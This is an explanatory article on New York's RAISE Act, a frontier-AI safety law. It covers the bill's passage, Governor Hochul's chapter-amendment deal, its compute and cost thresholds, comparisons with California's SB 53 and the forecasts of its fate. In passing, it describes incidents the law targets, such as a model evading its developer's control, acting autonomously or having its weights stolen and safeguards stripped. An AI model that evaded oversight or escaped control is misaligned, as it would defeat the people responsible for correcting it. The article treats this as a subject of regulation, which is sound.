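# New York's RAISE Act: what was forecast, what was signed, and how close it came to California's SB 53

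## How a New York bill becomes law, and the California laws that came first

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Both chambers of the legislature passed it in June 2025. For the next six months, people outside the negotiations could not be sure whether Governor Kathy Hochul would veto it, sign a stricter law than California's, or reduce it to a copy of California's. She signed it on 19 December 2025 in return for a rewrite that follows the California law closely but keeps some stricter duties. The rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

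Hochul, a Democrat, has been governor of New York since 2021, when she succeeded Andrew Cuomo. Alex Bores, a Democrat from the East Side of Manhattan, sponsored the bill in the Assembly, the lower chamber. Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, which passed it almost unanimously on 12 June, as Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Hochul's office said only that she would review it, and Bores had not heard whether she was inclined to sign it.

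### From the final vote to the governor's desk

The state constitution requires the legislature to present every bill it passes to the governor but sets no deadline, so the timing depends on each chamber's rules. If a bill passes the Assembly first, the Assembly must send it to the governor within 10, 30 or 45 days, depending on the season. If it passes the Senate first, as the RAISE Act did, the limit is 45 days unless the sponsoring senator asks for a hold. Sponsors usually ask for one and keep it in place until the governor calls for the bill. If the sponsor lifts the hold, the Senate must deliver the bill within seven days, so Gounardes could in theory have forced delivery.

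By long custom, sponsors wait for the governor's staff to call up their bills. *The Bill Passed*, by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, explains this as a way of coping with volume, since the legislature passes 800 or more bills a year, nearly all of them by June. The staff call up the bills in batches and hear from supporters and opponents in the meantime. Simple bills go first, while those that trouble the governor most can wait until New Year's Eve, when the governor has had the most time to decide and the fewest reporters are working.

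The RAISE Act reached Hochul on 9 December, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. The late date was good evidence that the bill was contentious, but it didn't help much in predicting what she would do. In 2024 she waited until 26 December to sign the Climate Change Superfund Act, which fossil fuel companies had fought hard.

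Once a bill arrives, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or to veto it and return it with her objections. If she does neither, the bill becomes law after the ten days unless the legislature has adjourned, under Section 7 of Article IV of the constitution, printed in the New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* (2014). Only after a final adjournment does a bill fail because she didn't sign it, which is called a pocket veto.

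The legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s, according to Reinvent Albany, which suspects that every pocket veto since then has been unconstitutional. In practice, Albany treats bills delivered from 22 December onwards as if the session had ended, so the governor has 30 days to act on them and any she ignores die. The RAISE Act reached Hochul well before that date. If she had done nothing by its 20 December deadline, the June bill would have become law as the legislature wrote it.

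A forecaster could have disregarded the chance that Hochul would let the bill become law, or die, by not acting on it. Reinvent Albany found no recent case of a New York bill becoming law unsigned, and Hochul had not used a pocket veto by the end of 2024, as City & State reported in *Hochul's end-of-year vetoes and signatures* (2024).

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but New York Focus called overrides unheard of in Albany in *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). About 60 of the bills Governor Hochul vetoed that year had passed unanimously. The lopsided vote for the RAISE Act therefore protected it from a veto much less than one might expect.

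### Chapter amendments

A New York governor can sign a bill and still change it through chapter amendments, which is what Bores meant when he told Tech Brew (2025) that the governor "isn't just in a binary choice". The governor, the Assembly speaker and the Senate majority leader first agree in private on what must change, usually with the sponsors present. The governor then signs the bill as passed. In the next session, the legislature passes a second bill, with its own number, that rewrites the first, and the governor signs that too.

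Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) gives a made-up example. The legislature votes to lower the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the change but does not want to be seen vetoing the bill, so she signs it on condition that the legislature raises the figure to $12,000 in the new year. Until that second bill, the chapter amendment, becomes law, the limit is $2,000. Most chapter amendments pass between January and March.

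No rule obliges the legislature to keep its promise to pass the second bill after the governor has signed the first, but Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which anyone had broken such a promise. Even after party control of the Senate changed in 2019, the new Democratic majority passed six chapter amendments to bills from the year before, though the original bills had met little opposition. The legislature probably has reason enough to keep its word, since it will have hundreds of bills before the same governor the following December.

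Chapter amendments vary widely in how much they change. In 2022 the legislature passed a bill letting the state comptroller review certain contracts above $85,000 before they were signed, and Hochul's amendment raised the threshold to $125,000, a change observers considered minor. At the other extreme, a governor can remove the purpose of a bill and keep its title. The public may not learn how much a bill has changed for some weeks, because the signing memo usually describes the changes in general terms and the text appears only when a legislator introduces the amending bill.

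A governor can also veto a bill as part of a deal to enact a new version. In December 2025, Hochul agreed to support a bill on medical aid in dying, but the original would receive a technical veto and a new version would be passed and signed in 2026, as City & State explained in *Hochul's year-end vetoes and signatures* (2025). Whether Hochul would sign the RAISE Act was a separate question from what the law would finally require, and much easier to forecast.

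### What the record suggested

Hochul's veto rate is remarkably steady. The 2022 figures come from New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill Hochul Vetoed in 2022* (2023), the 2024 figures from City & State, and the 2025 figures from both outlets at the end of December 2025.

| Year | Passed | Signed | Vetoed | Vetoed, share of passed | Signed with amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,010 | 841 | 165 | 16% | 115 |
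| 2024 | 805 | 678 | 124 | 15% | no figure |
| 2025 | 856 | 713 | 140 | 16% | 88 |

The figure of 88 amended bills comes from subtracting 140 vetoes from the 228 bills that New York Focus counted as vetoed or amended by Hochul in 2025. A forecaster in the summer of 2025 had data only from earlier years, but those years gave the same starting estimate of about an 84% chance that she would sign a given bill.

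The rate of amendments is harder to establish. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) that Hochul had changed roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any predecessor. As a share of signed bills, amendments match that rate in 2022 (115 of 841, or 14%) and are slightly lower in 2025, at one in eight. In December 2025, Bores put the rate at one in three. Neither year in the table supports that, even counting vetoes, since vetoed and amended bills together made up 28% of the total in 2022 and 27% in 2025. He may have been thinking of 2024, when Hochul vetoed less and negotiated more, or only of the kinds of bills that get negotiated.

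That last possibility matters more than the arithmetic. Many of the bills in the denominator matter only to the people they benefit. In 2025 Hochul signed more than 20 that extended benefits to particular public employees, including one police officer in Port Chester. A bill that large technology companies oppose and that the governor leaves until December belongs in a different group. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that she signed 73 bills and vetoed 49 in the final big batch of 2025, a veto rate of 40%.

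Some of that veto risk did not apply to the RAISE Act. Hochul cites the cost to the state budget in about half her vetoes, and she rejects bills creating task forces and commissions in large batches (29 with one memo in 2024). The RAISE Act put most of its costs on AI developers. Overall, a veto was a real possibility, perhaps somewhat likelier than the yearly average, but the best single guess was that she would sign the bill with amendments. The chance of amendment was much higher than one in seven.

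Two earlier vetoes showed that Hochul might reject a bill even after the legislature had passed it. In June 2023 the legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements, the contracts that stop employees from leaving for a rival. Businesses disliked the bill. Hochul tried to limit the ban to lower-level jobs, but the talks failed, WRVO (2024) reported. She waited until 22 December to request the bill and then vetoed it. In 2022 she had also vetoed a bill by Gounardes to protect freelance workers, on the ground that the labour department lacked the money to run it.

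The second precedent was closer in subject. The LOADinG Act of 2024 (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) restricted how state agencies may use software to make decisions about people. Hochul signed it with chapter amendments. City & State described these as "some tweaks" to the provisions on workers and on disclosure, while the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke thought they were heavy and significantly narrowed the bill. The firm's account is the better guide to the law's substance because its lawyers were reading for what the statute required. The legislature can later recover some of what it loses in chapter amendments. In 2025 it passed a follow-up bill requiring agencies to disclose their automated tools and assess their effects, and Hochul signed it, apparently without changes.

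### Frontier models and the two California bills

California had already taken two similar bills through its legislature. Both states' bills apply to frontier models, which they define mainly by a compute threshold, a minimum number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A leading AI chip of 2023, which performs about 10^15 operations a second, would take about 3,200 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take about 116 days.

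Legislators like this measure because a developer knows the approximate number before training begins, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But compute is still a proxy for capability. A better training method can produce the same abilities with less compute, and so can distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one at a fraction of the cost. The June bill counted a model as a frontier model only if its compute also cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent at least $5 million on the distillation. MultiState expected the bill to reach OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and few others.

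SB 1047, the first of the California bills, used the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million. It would have required developers to guard against catastrophic misuse and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general take them to court over serious harm. The technology industry campaigned hard against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The objection applied almost unchanged to the RAISE Act. New York's governor, also a Democrat and with national ambitions for her state's technology sector, could follow Newsom's example if she wanted to veto the bill. MultiState predicted a lobbying effort on the same scale in Albany.

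SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was California's second attempt, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech*, 2025). It is essentially a disclosure law. Large developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the state, but they still decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Observers generally consider it the lighter of the two approaches, and an anonymous source told Transformer for *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that it "was always meant to be a floor".

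When New York's legislature voted in June, SB 53 was not yet law, so the obvious comparison was with the bill Newsom had vetoed. By the time Hochul called up the RAISE Act in December, another large Democratic state had a statute that she could ask her legislature to copy through chapter amendments.

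## The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025

Bores introduced the RAISE Act in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, according to the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on 27 March. The sponsors rewrote it twice, with new texts dated 3 June and 9 June, and both chambers passed it on 12 June, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025), a dated history of the bill.

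### The cuts before the vote

The March text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. It also protected employees and contractors who told the company or the attorney general about serious risks. Both provisions were still in the Senate's 3 June text but not in the 9 June text, which the chambers voted on three days later.

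| Provision | 27 March | 3 June | 9 June (passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | yes | yes | no |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | yes | no |
| Safety protocol due before training begins | yes | yes | no |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of compute cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of compute cost | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cost above which a distilled model counts | none | none | $5 million |

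According to MultiState, Bores said New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the dropped whistleblower section. The audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Days after the vote, a working group advising California on frontier AI recommended the kind of independent assessment that New York had just dropped. Cutting the audits probably mattered more than cutting the whistleblower section, because without them nobody outside a company would routinely check whether it was following its own safety plan.

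The change from percentage fines to fixed sums was less of a concession than it looks. It lowered the maximum fine for developers that had spent more than $200 million on training compute, but raised it for those that had spent less. A developer that had spent $2 billion would have risked a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation under the March text and up to $10 million under the June bill.

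The Assembly passed the bill 119 to 22. Democrats voted 95 to 0 in favour and Republicans 24 to 22, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading in his AI newsletter. The Senate passed it 58 to 1, and Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat, cast the only vote against. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the official transcript, shows that senators took up the bill right after three on property tax exemptions in Nassau County, and that only Gounardes spoke on it.

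Gounardes told the chamber that this would be the first law in the country to require safety plans from AI developers. He also said that the head of Anthropic had asked for safety plans, guardrails and a "pull-the-plug contingency plan", and that the RAISE Act was the response. But the bill had no shutdown requirement. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) cited that omission as one way the sponsors had learned from the defeat of SB 1047.

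### Who had to comply

The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), placed its duties on "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The definition did not depend on revenue, profit or number of users. The bill exempted universities when they were doing academic research, and a company that bought the full rights to a model took over its duties under the bill.

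The bill defined a model's compute cost as the cost of its final training run alone, at average published cloud prices. This excluded experiments, abandoned runs, salaries and data. Because the bill used cloud prices, a company could not lower the figure by owning its chips.

Whether the compute test or the cost test was harder to meet depended on the price of chips. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours at full speed, or about 69 million at a more realistic 40% of full speed. A run that just crossed the compute threshold would therefore also pass $100 million if renting a chip cost more than about $1.44 an hour. Published prices in mid-2025 were mostly higher, so the compute test was harder to meet. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have become the harder one, exempting some models above 10^26 operations.

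Few companies were near either threshold. Mowshowitz, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, thought xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only existing model above 10^26 operations. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores about an earlier version for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, expected the bill to cover roughly ten companies. The bill applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so a company could be covered without having an office there. MultiState thought this would make the bill a national standard in practice.

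The bill needed a separate clause for distilled models. A developer makes one by having a large model (the teacher) answer many questions, then training a smaller model (the student) to reproduce the answers. Developers make the cheaper versions of their flagship models this way, and OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing the same with ChatGPT's outputs.

If the June bill had used only a compute threshold, a company could have avoided its duties by keeping a $500 million teacher model unreleased and releasing a $20 million student model instead. The bill's $5 million rule for distilled models prevented this, but only if the student's capabilities were "similar or equivalent" to the teacher's. The bill did not specify how similar they had to be.

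The clause did less about distillation by outsiders. Mowshowitz passed on a forecast from OpenAI's o3-pro model that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models and about six more would be spending over $5 million on distillation. Such a distiller would have had a frontier model, but the bill's duties applied only to large developers, and the distiller would not have been one until its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million. A company in DeepSeek's alleged position could have copied an American model for $6 million without taking on any duties under the bill.

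### What the bill required

The duties all related to "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model had caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model itself, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill therefore required both harm on that scale and one of these two causes, although the National Law Review listed help with weapons and large-scale crime as separate triggers alongside the casualty and damage figures.

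The bill's definition of critical harm left gaps. Suppose a criminal used a model to help plan and carry out a computer attack on a power grid, causing $2 billion in damage. The definition would not have covered this, because the attack involved none of the listed kinds of weapon and a human directed it.

Critics also complained that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models. In the March text, a developer's activities only had to make it "substantially easier or more likely" for someone to inflict the harm. The June bill required all three of these conditions: the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented the harm. This addresses much of the complaint, but less of it for developers who publish their models'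 weights (the numbers that training adjusts), because anyone can then alter the model and the developer cannot recall it. Misuse of such a model is foreseeable, and a court might have decided that keeping the weights private was the better design.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a "safety and security protocol". This had to describe:

- protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm;
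- cybersecurity good enough to reduce the risk of theft or misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- detailed procedures for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, for instance if someone modified it or it evaded its developer's control;
- the senior staff responsible for compliance.

The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact it to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy or legally confidential information. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer also had to review the protocol every year and keep records of its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill prohibited knowingly false or misleading statements in any of these documents.

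The bill defined "deploy" more broadly than usual, to include any use of a model except to train or develop that model, evaluate models or comply with the law. Mowshowitz took the word to mean giving outsiders access. But a company that used a new model to write its commercial software would have deployed it, even if it never gave customers access to the model.

Beyond its documentation duties, the developer had to implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm and hold back any frontier model whose deployment "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". MultiState described this ban as applying to models that the developer itself determined to be too risky, which would let a company release anything if it avoided looking for dangers. The bill contained no such qualification, so a court could find the risk unreasonable whatever the company believed.

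The bill required developers to report any safety incident involving their models to the attorney general and the homeland security division within 72 hours. A safety incident meant either actual critical harm or one of four other kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm": a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use.

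Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, by seeking a court order or civil penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Private citizens could not sue under the bill, but it left other laws in place, so victims could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim. The attorney general could act before anyone was hurt, and a court order could in principle have taken a model off the market.

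### Two examples

The June bill would have covered developers regardless of revenue. For example, a laboratory with no revenue might spend $150 million on the final training run of a single model, using more than 10^26 operations, and offer the model free to people in New York. It would have had the same obligations as Google. It would have needed a published protocol, test records and safeguards before the release, and the deployment ban would have applied to it. A first violation could have cost it $10 million. SB 53 and the amended law define a large frontier developer by revenue above $500 million, so this laboratory would not qualify as one under either.

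If $60 million of the $150 million had gone on experiments and failed runs, the final run would have cost $90 million, and the laboratory would have had no frontier model and therefore no duties under the bill. If the run had cost the full $150 million but the laboratory had stored the model without deploying it, it would not have needed a protocol, because that duty began with deployment, but it would still have had to report safety incidents.

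Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt. They can run the model on rented chips, beyond the developer's controls, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Theft of weights was on the bill's list. It counted even if nobody was injured, but only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

Whether a theft had to be reported would usually have depended on the developer's own tests. If they showed that the model, without its safeguards, gave real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer would have had to report the theft. If they showed no such ability, it could have argued that the theft was only a commercial loss and reported nothing. The developer would have made that judgement first, and the state might never have learned of it.

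A developer had 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. If it noticed odd network traffic on Monday and had convincing evidence of a theft by noon on Tuesday, the report was due by noon on Friday. The report had to give the date, a short plain description and the reason the event qualified. Mowshowitz offered a two-sentence sample in which the company said it was now more worried about future unauthorised access. The sample would also have needed to connect the event to critical harm, which might have taken one more sentence.

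The developer would have committed a violation by reporting the theft late or by failing to implement the security measures in its protocol, but the theft itself would not have been a violation by the developer. If both violations happened in the same week, a court would have had to decide whether the late report was a "subsequent" violation, with the higher limit of $30 million.

### Strict law or transparency bill

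Readers of the June bill had good grounds to expect a stricter law than California's, particularly once they could compare it with SB 53 in September. The main grounds were the ban and the safeguards duty, since SB 53 leaves the decision to release a model with its developer. The June bill also covered companies without revenue. It set a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with 15 days for most reports under SB 53, and a top penalty of $30 million, compared with $1 million.

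Mowshowitz strongly supported the bill but called it "centrally a transparency bill" and thought the sponsors had tried very hard to avoid imposing substantial costs. Most of the affected companies already published safety plans and would mainly have had to add the tests they intended to run. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, had called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. Mowshowitz replied that none of them would have had to do anything. Labenz, a self-described opponent of premature regulation, had called even the earlier version, which included audits, about the least burdensome regulation one could realistically expect to pass.

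Mowshowitz was surely right about ordinary running costs. Writing a protocol and keeping test records costs little compared with a $100 million training run, and the largest developers could have afforded even the maximum fine. But compliance costs are a poor measure of the ban's effect, because the ban would have cost nothing until the attorney general invoked it, and a company might then have lost its main product. Mowshowitz himself noted that the state could act against an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred.

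### How much "unreasonable" left open

The June bill did not define "unreasonable" or give any agency the power to write rules that might have defined it. The attorney general would have chosen the first cases, and judges would have decided what the word meant.

Courts regularly use the idea in negligence law. Under a well-known test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant acts unreasonably by skipping a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a model's release might lead to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a court values each life at $10 million, for a total loss of $10 billion. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 million, and a $20 million safeguard looks excessive. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm rises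 to $100 million, and leaving the safeguard out looks reckless. Expert estimates of AI risk differ by more than that factor of 100, and there is no record of past attacks to settle the matter.

A court would also have needed a baseline for measuring a model's risk. A model that explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium adds little risk if a rival's model already explains it. The bill referred to the risk that deployment "would create", which suggests that only the added risk counted. But then every developer could have argued that its model added little risk because other developers' models already provided the same help.

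The bill did give judges a benchmark, because it required developers to take account of "industry best practices" in their annual reviews. A company well behind its competitors would have been at legal risk. The best evidence would have been the company's own test results, but the bill gave the attorney general access on request only to the protocol. Seeing the results would probably have required a subpoena or a lawsuit.

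The attorney general's easiest case would have been against a company that released a model after its own tests showed it was dangerous. A judge would probably have been reluctant to order a model off the market if the tests were ambiguous, experts disagreed and it had not yet harmed anyone, but a developer's lawyers could not have promised that. Under SB 53, they largely don't have to consider whether a judge would order a model off the market.

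## June to early December 2025: predictions of a signature, a veto or a weaker law

Between the legislature's vote on 12 June and the bill's delivery to Hochul on 9 December, some people thought she might veto the RAISE Act, some expected New York to get a stricter law than California's, and some expected her to sign it only after weakening it. Commentators often conflated these predictions. A statement that the bill would probably become law could mean that New York would soon forbid companies to deploy unreasonably risky models, or only that some law with the same name would exist. Groups that wanted a veto were also easy to mistake for groups that expected one.

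### Calls for a veto and forecasts of one

By 16 June, within days of the vote, technology companies and their trade groups were pressing Hochul to veto the bill, according to WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025). The best placed of them was Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) listed the RAISE Act with two other bills the industry wanted her to reject, one on health data and one on warnings for addictive online platforms. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two national trade groups, also asked for a veto.

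These groups were telling Hochul what she should do, but no named commentator seems to have publicly predicted between June and early December that she would veto the bill. MultiState came closest. In an analysis the week after the vote, it asked whether the bill was "CA SB 1047 Redux?", expected a lobbying "tsunami" like the one that preceded Newsom's veto, and warned of a long road to a signature. Those comparisons could suggest another veto, but MultiState also pointed to chapter amendments, an option Newsom did not have once SB 1047 reached him.

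Others in June were unsure. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, wrote in its newsletter that the bill's final shape, "possibly even its survival", remained an open question. National Law Review said it was unclear whether Hochul would sign.

The comparison with SB 1047 was reasonable in June, when Newsom's veto of that bill was the only precedent for a governor's decision on a frontier AI bill. It became much weaker on 29 September, when Newsom signed SB 53, which was less demanding than SB 1047. His two decisions suggested that a Democratic governor would accept regulation of this kind if its terms were mild enough.

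### Expectations of a stricter law

Law firms and advocates mostly described the bill as the legislature had passed it. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips told clients in *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law* (23 June 2025) that New York could become the first state with enforceable safety standards for frontier models. The Center for AI Safety thought it would be the most significant state AI law in the country. Both statements were conditional on Hochul signing the bill, and neither gave a probability that the June text would survive.

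By October, the RAISE Act could be compared with an enacted California law, SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Poised to Be at the Forefront of AI Regulation* (2025) told the law firm's clients that the bill closely mirrored SB 53 but differed in scope. *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, called the bill arguably more ambitious than SB 53, partly because it would cover developers without revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

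The only numerical forecast of whether the June text would survive came from o3-pro, then one of OpenAI's strongest AI models. Mowshowitz reported in June that it gave the bill a 65% chance of becoming law as passed and a 15% chance of becoming law with chapter amendments, which left 20% for a veto or some other failure.

The 80% total that o3-pro gave for a signature was close to the share of all bills that Hochul signs. Its figures also implied that, if she signed, the chance of amendment was 15 in 80, or about 19%, not far above the rate of roughly one in seven for all her bills. Whether or not the model reasoned from these rates, its answer would have suited an ordinary bill better than one this contentious. Its 65% for a signature without amendment was the weakest of the published figures, even judged only on information available in June.

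### Expectations of a weaker law

MultiState and Bloomberg Government both raised the possibility of a weaker law in June, but neither predicted that Hochul would negotiate changes. MultiState noted that chapter amendments could range from technical adjustments to significant dilution. Bloomberg Government wrote on 23 June that Hochul might negotiate changes because doing so could avoid alienating businesses, civil rights groups or legislators.

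The firmest forecast came in early October, the week after SB 53 became law. Insiders told Transformer that a veto was unlikely, especially now that California had acted, but they worried that industry pressure would weaken the bill. Transformer identified two provisions at risk: the deployment ban and the requirement that safety plans appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. Its sources expected serious negotiations to start within weeks and Hochul to sign by early January. This was the most useful forecast of the period because it addressed whether she would sign separately from how the bill might change. But it included no probabilities, and the unnamed insiders may have voiced their worries partly to rally supporters.

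Hochul revealed little about her plans, but her remarks fitted the insiders' view. Before the vote, at an Axios (2025) conference in New York, she mocked a Republican congresswoman for not knowing that the party's tax bill would bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The following week she wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that the ban "undermines the states' fundamental right and responsibility" to protect their citizens. Earlier in the year she had also approved rules for AI companions (chatbots that offer emotional support). It would have been awkward for her to defend New York's right to regulate AI and then veto the legislature's most important AI bill.

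She also had reasons to listen to the industry. She was a strong backer of Empire AI, a research consortium of universities and private donors based in Buffalo, and in August she said she was "seeking a balance" on the RAISE Act. In September she voiced concerns from both sides, saying "It's hard when one state has a set of rules, another state does", and then that "a lot of companies should be adopting these internal controls themselves". A veto would have addressed the first concern and the June bill the second. A New York law that matched another state's would have addressed both, and by the end of September California had enacted SB 53, which New York could match.

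The trade groups also changed their request. In October *The New York Times* reported that the president of a technology industry association had asked Hochul to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Gounardes and Bores had stressed the similarity on the day Newsom signed SB 53, writing in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), "Like California's new law, our RAISE Act does a simple, crucial thing". The comparison made their bill look safe to sign, but it also made it harder to explain why New York needed different wording.

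On 2 December Bores, the bill's sponsor, said he expected to discuss changes to its text (chapter amendments) with the governor's office "in the next few weeks".

### What the markets measured

Manifold is a website where people bet play money, called mana, on future events, and the price of an outcome serves as an estimate of its probability. In its larger market on the bill, *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, traders bet on whether the bill would be law, passed by the legislature but not law, or not passed. In a smaller one, *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?* (2025), they bet on whether Hochul would sign it by 31 December. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averages its users' probability estimates instead of running a market. Its similar question, *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), had a deadline of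 7 February 2026.

| When (2025) | Forecaster | Chance of enactment |
|---|---|---|
| June | Manifold | 57% |
| June | o3-pro, with or without amendments | 80% |
| Early August | Manifold, larger market | 63% |
| Mid-August | Manifold, smaller market | 59% |
| Mid-October | Manifold, larger market | 62% |
| Late October | Manifold, smaller market | 60% |
| 28 November to about 5 December | Good Judgment Open | 58.8% |
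| Early December | Manifold, larger market | 70% |
| 8 December | Manifold, both markets | 80% |

The Good Judgment Open figure is undated, but it almost certainly comes from the question's first week, before Hochul had called for the bill. The question opened on 28 November, and the site showed only how the forecast had changed over the past day. For older questions, it also shows the change over the past week and month.

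It had also jumped by almost 28 percentage points in 24 hours. A day earlier, the site's users had put the chance of enactment at about 31%, the only published forecast of the period in which failure was clearly more likely than success. The 31% figure probably reflected the first few people to answer, since a large crowd rarely changes its mind that much in a day without news.

Prices on Manifold barely moved when Newsom signed SB 53, although Transformer's insiders took the signing as strong evidence against a veto. This was probably because hardly anyone was trading, rather than because traders disagreed with the insiders. The larger market had 19 traders in early August and 21 in mid-October, and the total amount traded was about 31,000 mana on both dates. The smaller market went from six traders to seven between August and October.

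Some of the trading had little to do with the bill. Late in the year, a trader on the smaller market pushed the price down because the year was nearly over and nothing had happened, but admitted to not knowing the details. Another trader replied that people expected Hochul to decide around Christmas. Lowering the odds as time runs out is sensible for many questions, but it works badly for contentious bills in New York.

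In August and October, traders in the larger market put a 36% chance on the bill having passed the legislature without becoming law by 1 January. That outcome covered a veto but also a signature a few days into the new year, which Transformer's sources thought possible, so the implied chance of a veto was somewhat below 36%. Good Judgment Open's users gave enactment a lower probability than Manifold's traders did, although their February deadline allowed for a late signature and should have made their estimate higher.

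None of these questions measured whether the law would be strict. Under the larger market's rules, even substantial amendments would not count against enactment unless they made the bill a fundamentally different one. On 6 December the market's creator confirmed that a substantially weakened version would still count as enactment. This may partly explain why the market rose from 70% to 80% over the following days, although it later fell to 43% as traders argued over how much the bill could change and still count.

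A forecaster might have accepted the market's 8 December price of 80% for a signature and also thought, as the insiders' warnings suggested, that a signed bill had a 75% chance of being heavily amended. That forecaster would have put the chance of a heavily amended law at 60%, of a law close to the June bill at 20%, and of a veto at 20%. On those estimates, anyone who read the market price as the chance that New York would ban risky deployments would have been too high by a factor of four.

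### The case against the bill and the replies

Some of the opponents' arguments were better reasons to amend the bill than to veto it. The Chamber of Progress argued in a letter to Hochul that the bill was unnecessary, saying it lacked a clear rationale, a concrete public benefit and "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today".

Bores answered in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. If one company skips its safety tests and releases its model first, its rivals have a reason to skip theirs. He argued that a legal minimum takes away that advantage, much as New York's cybersecurity rules had set minimum standards for security. Bores told Transformer that the idea for the bill came from the companies' failure to keep safety commitments they had made to the White House in 2023.

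Supporters also said that the largest developers already did most of what the bill required. That suggested compliance would cost them little, but it also gave some support to the Chamber's view that the bill would achieve little. The bill could still be useful if its purpose is to stop companies from abandoning their safety plans later. A company that publishes a plan voluntarily can drop it when a competitor gets ahead, which is when a legal duty matters most.

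#### Startups

The most widely advertised objection was that the bill would hurt small companies. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the bill would "crush small startups with compliance burdens" and drive businesses out of the state. The Chamber of Progress made the same claim in its line about an "eviction notice" for 9,000 AI startups.

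This was false as a statement about who had to comply, because the bill set a $100 million spending threshold. A startup that had spent $5 million would have been far below it, and one that built its product on OpenAI's or Google's models would have had no spending that counted toward it. The exceptions were a few extremely well-funded laboratories, such as Safe Superintelligence, that are startups only because they are young and have little revenue.

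A company that met the bill's criteria could have avoided it only by refusing to serve New York, a state of about 20 million people, so moving to New Jersey would not have helped.

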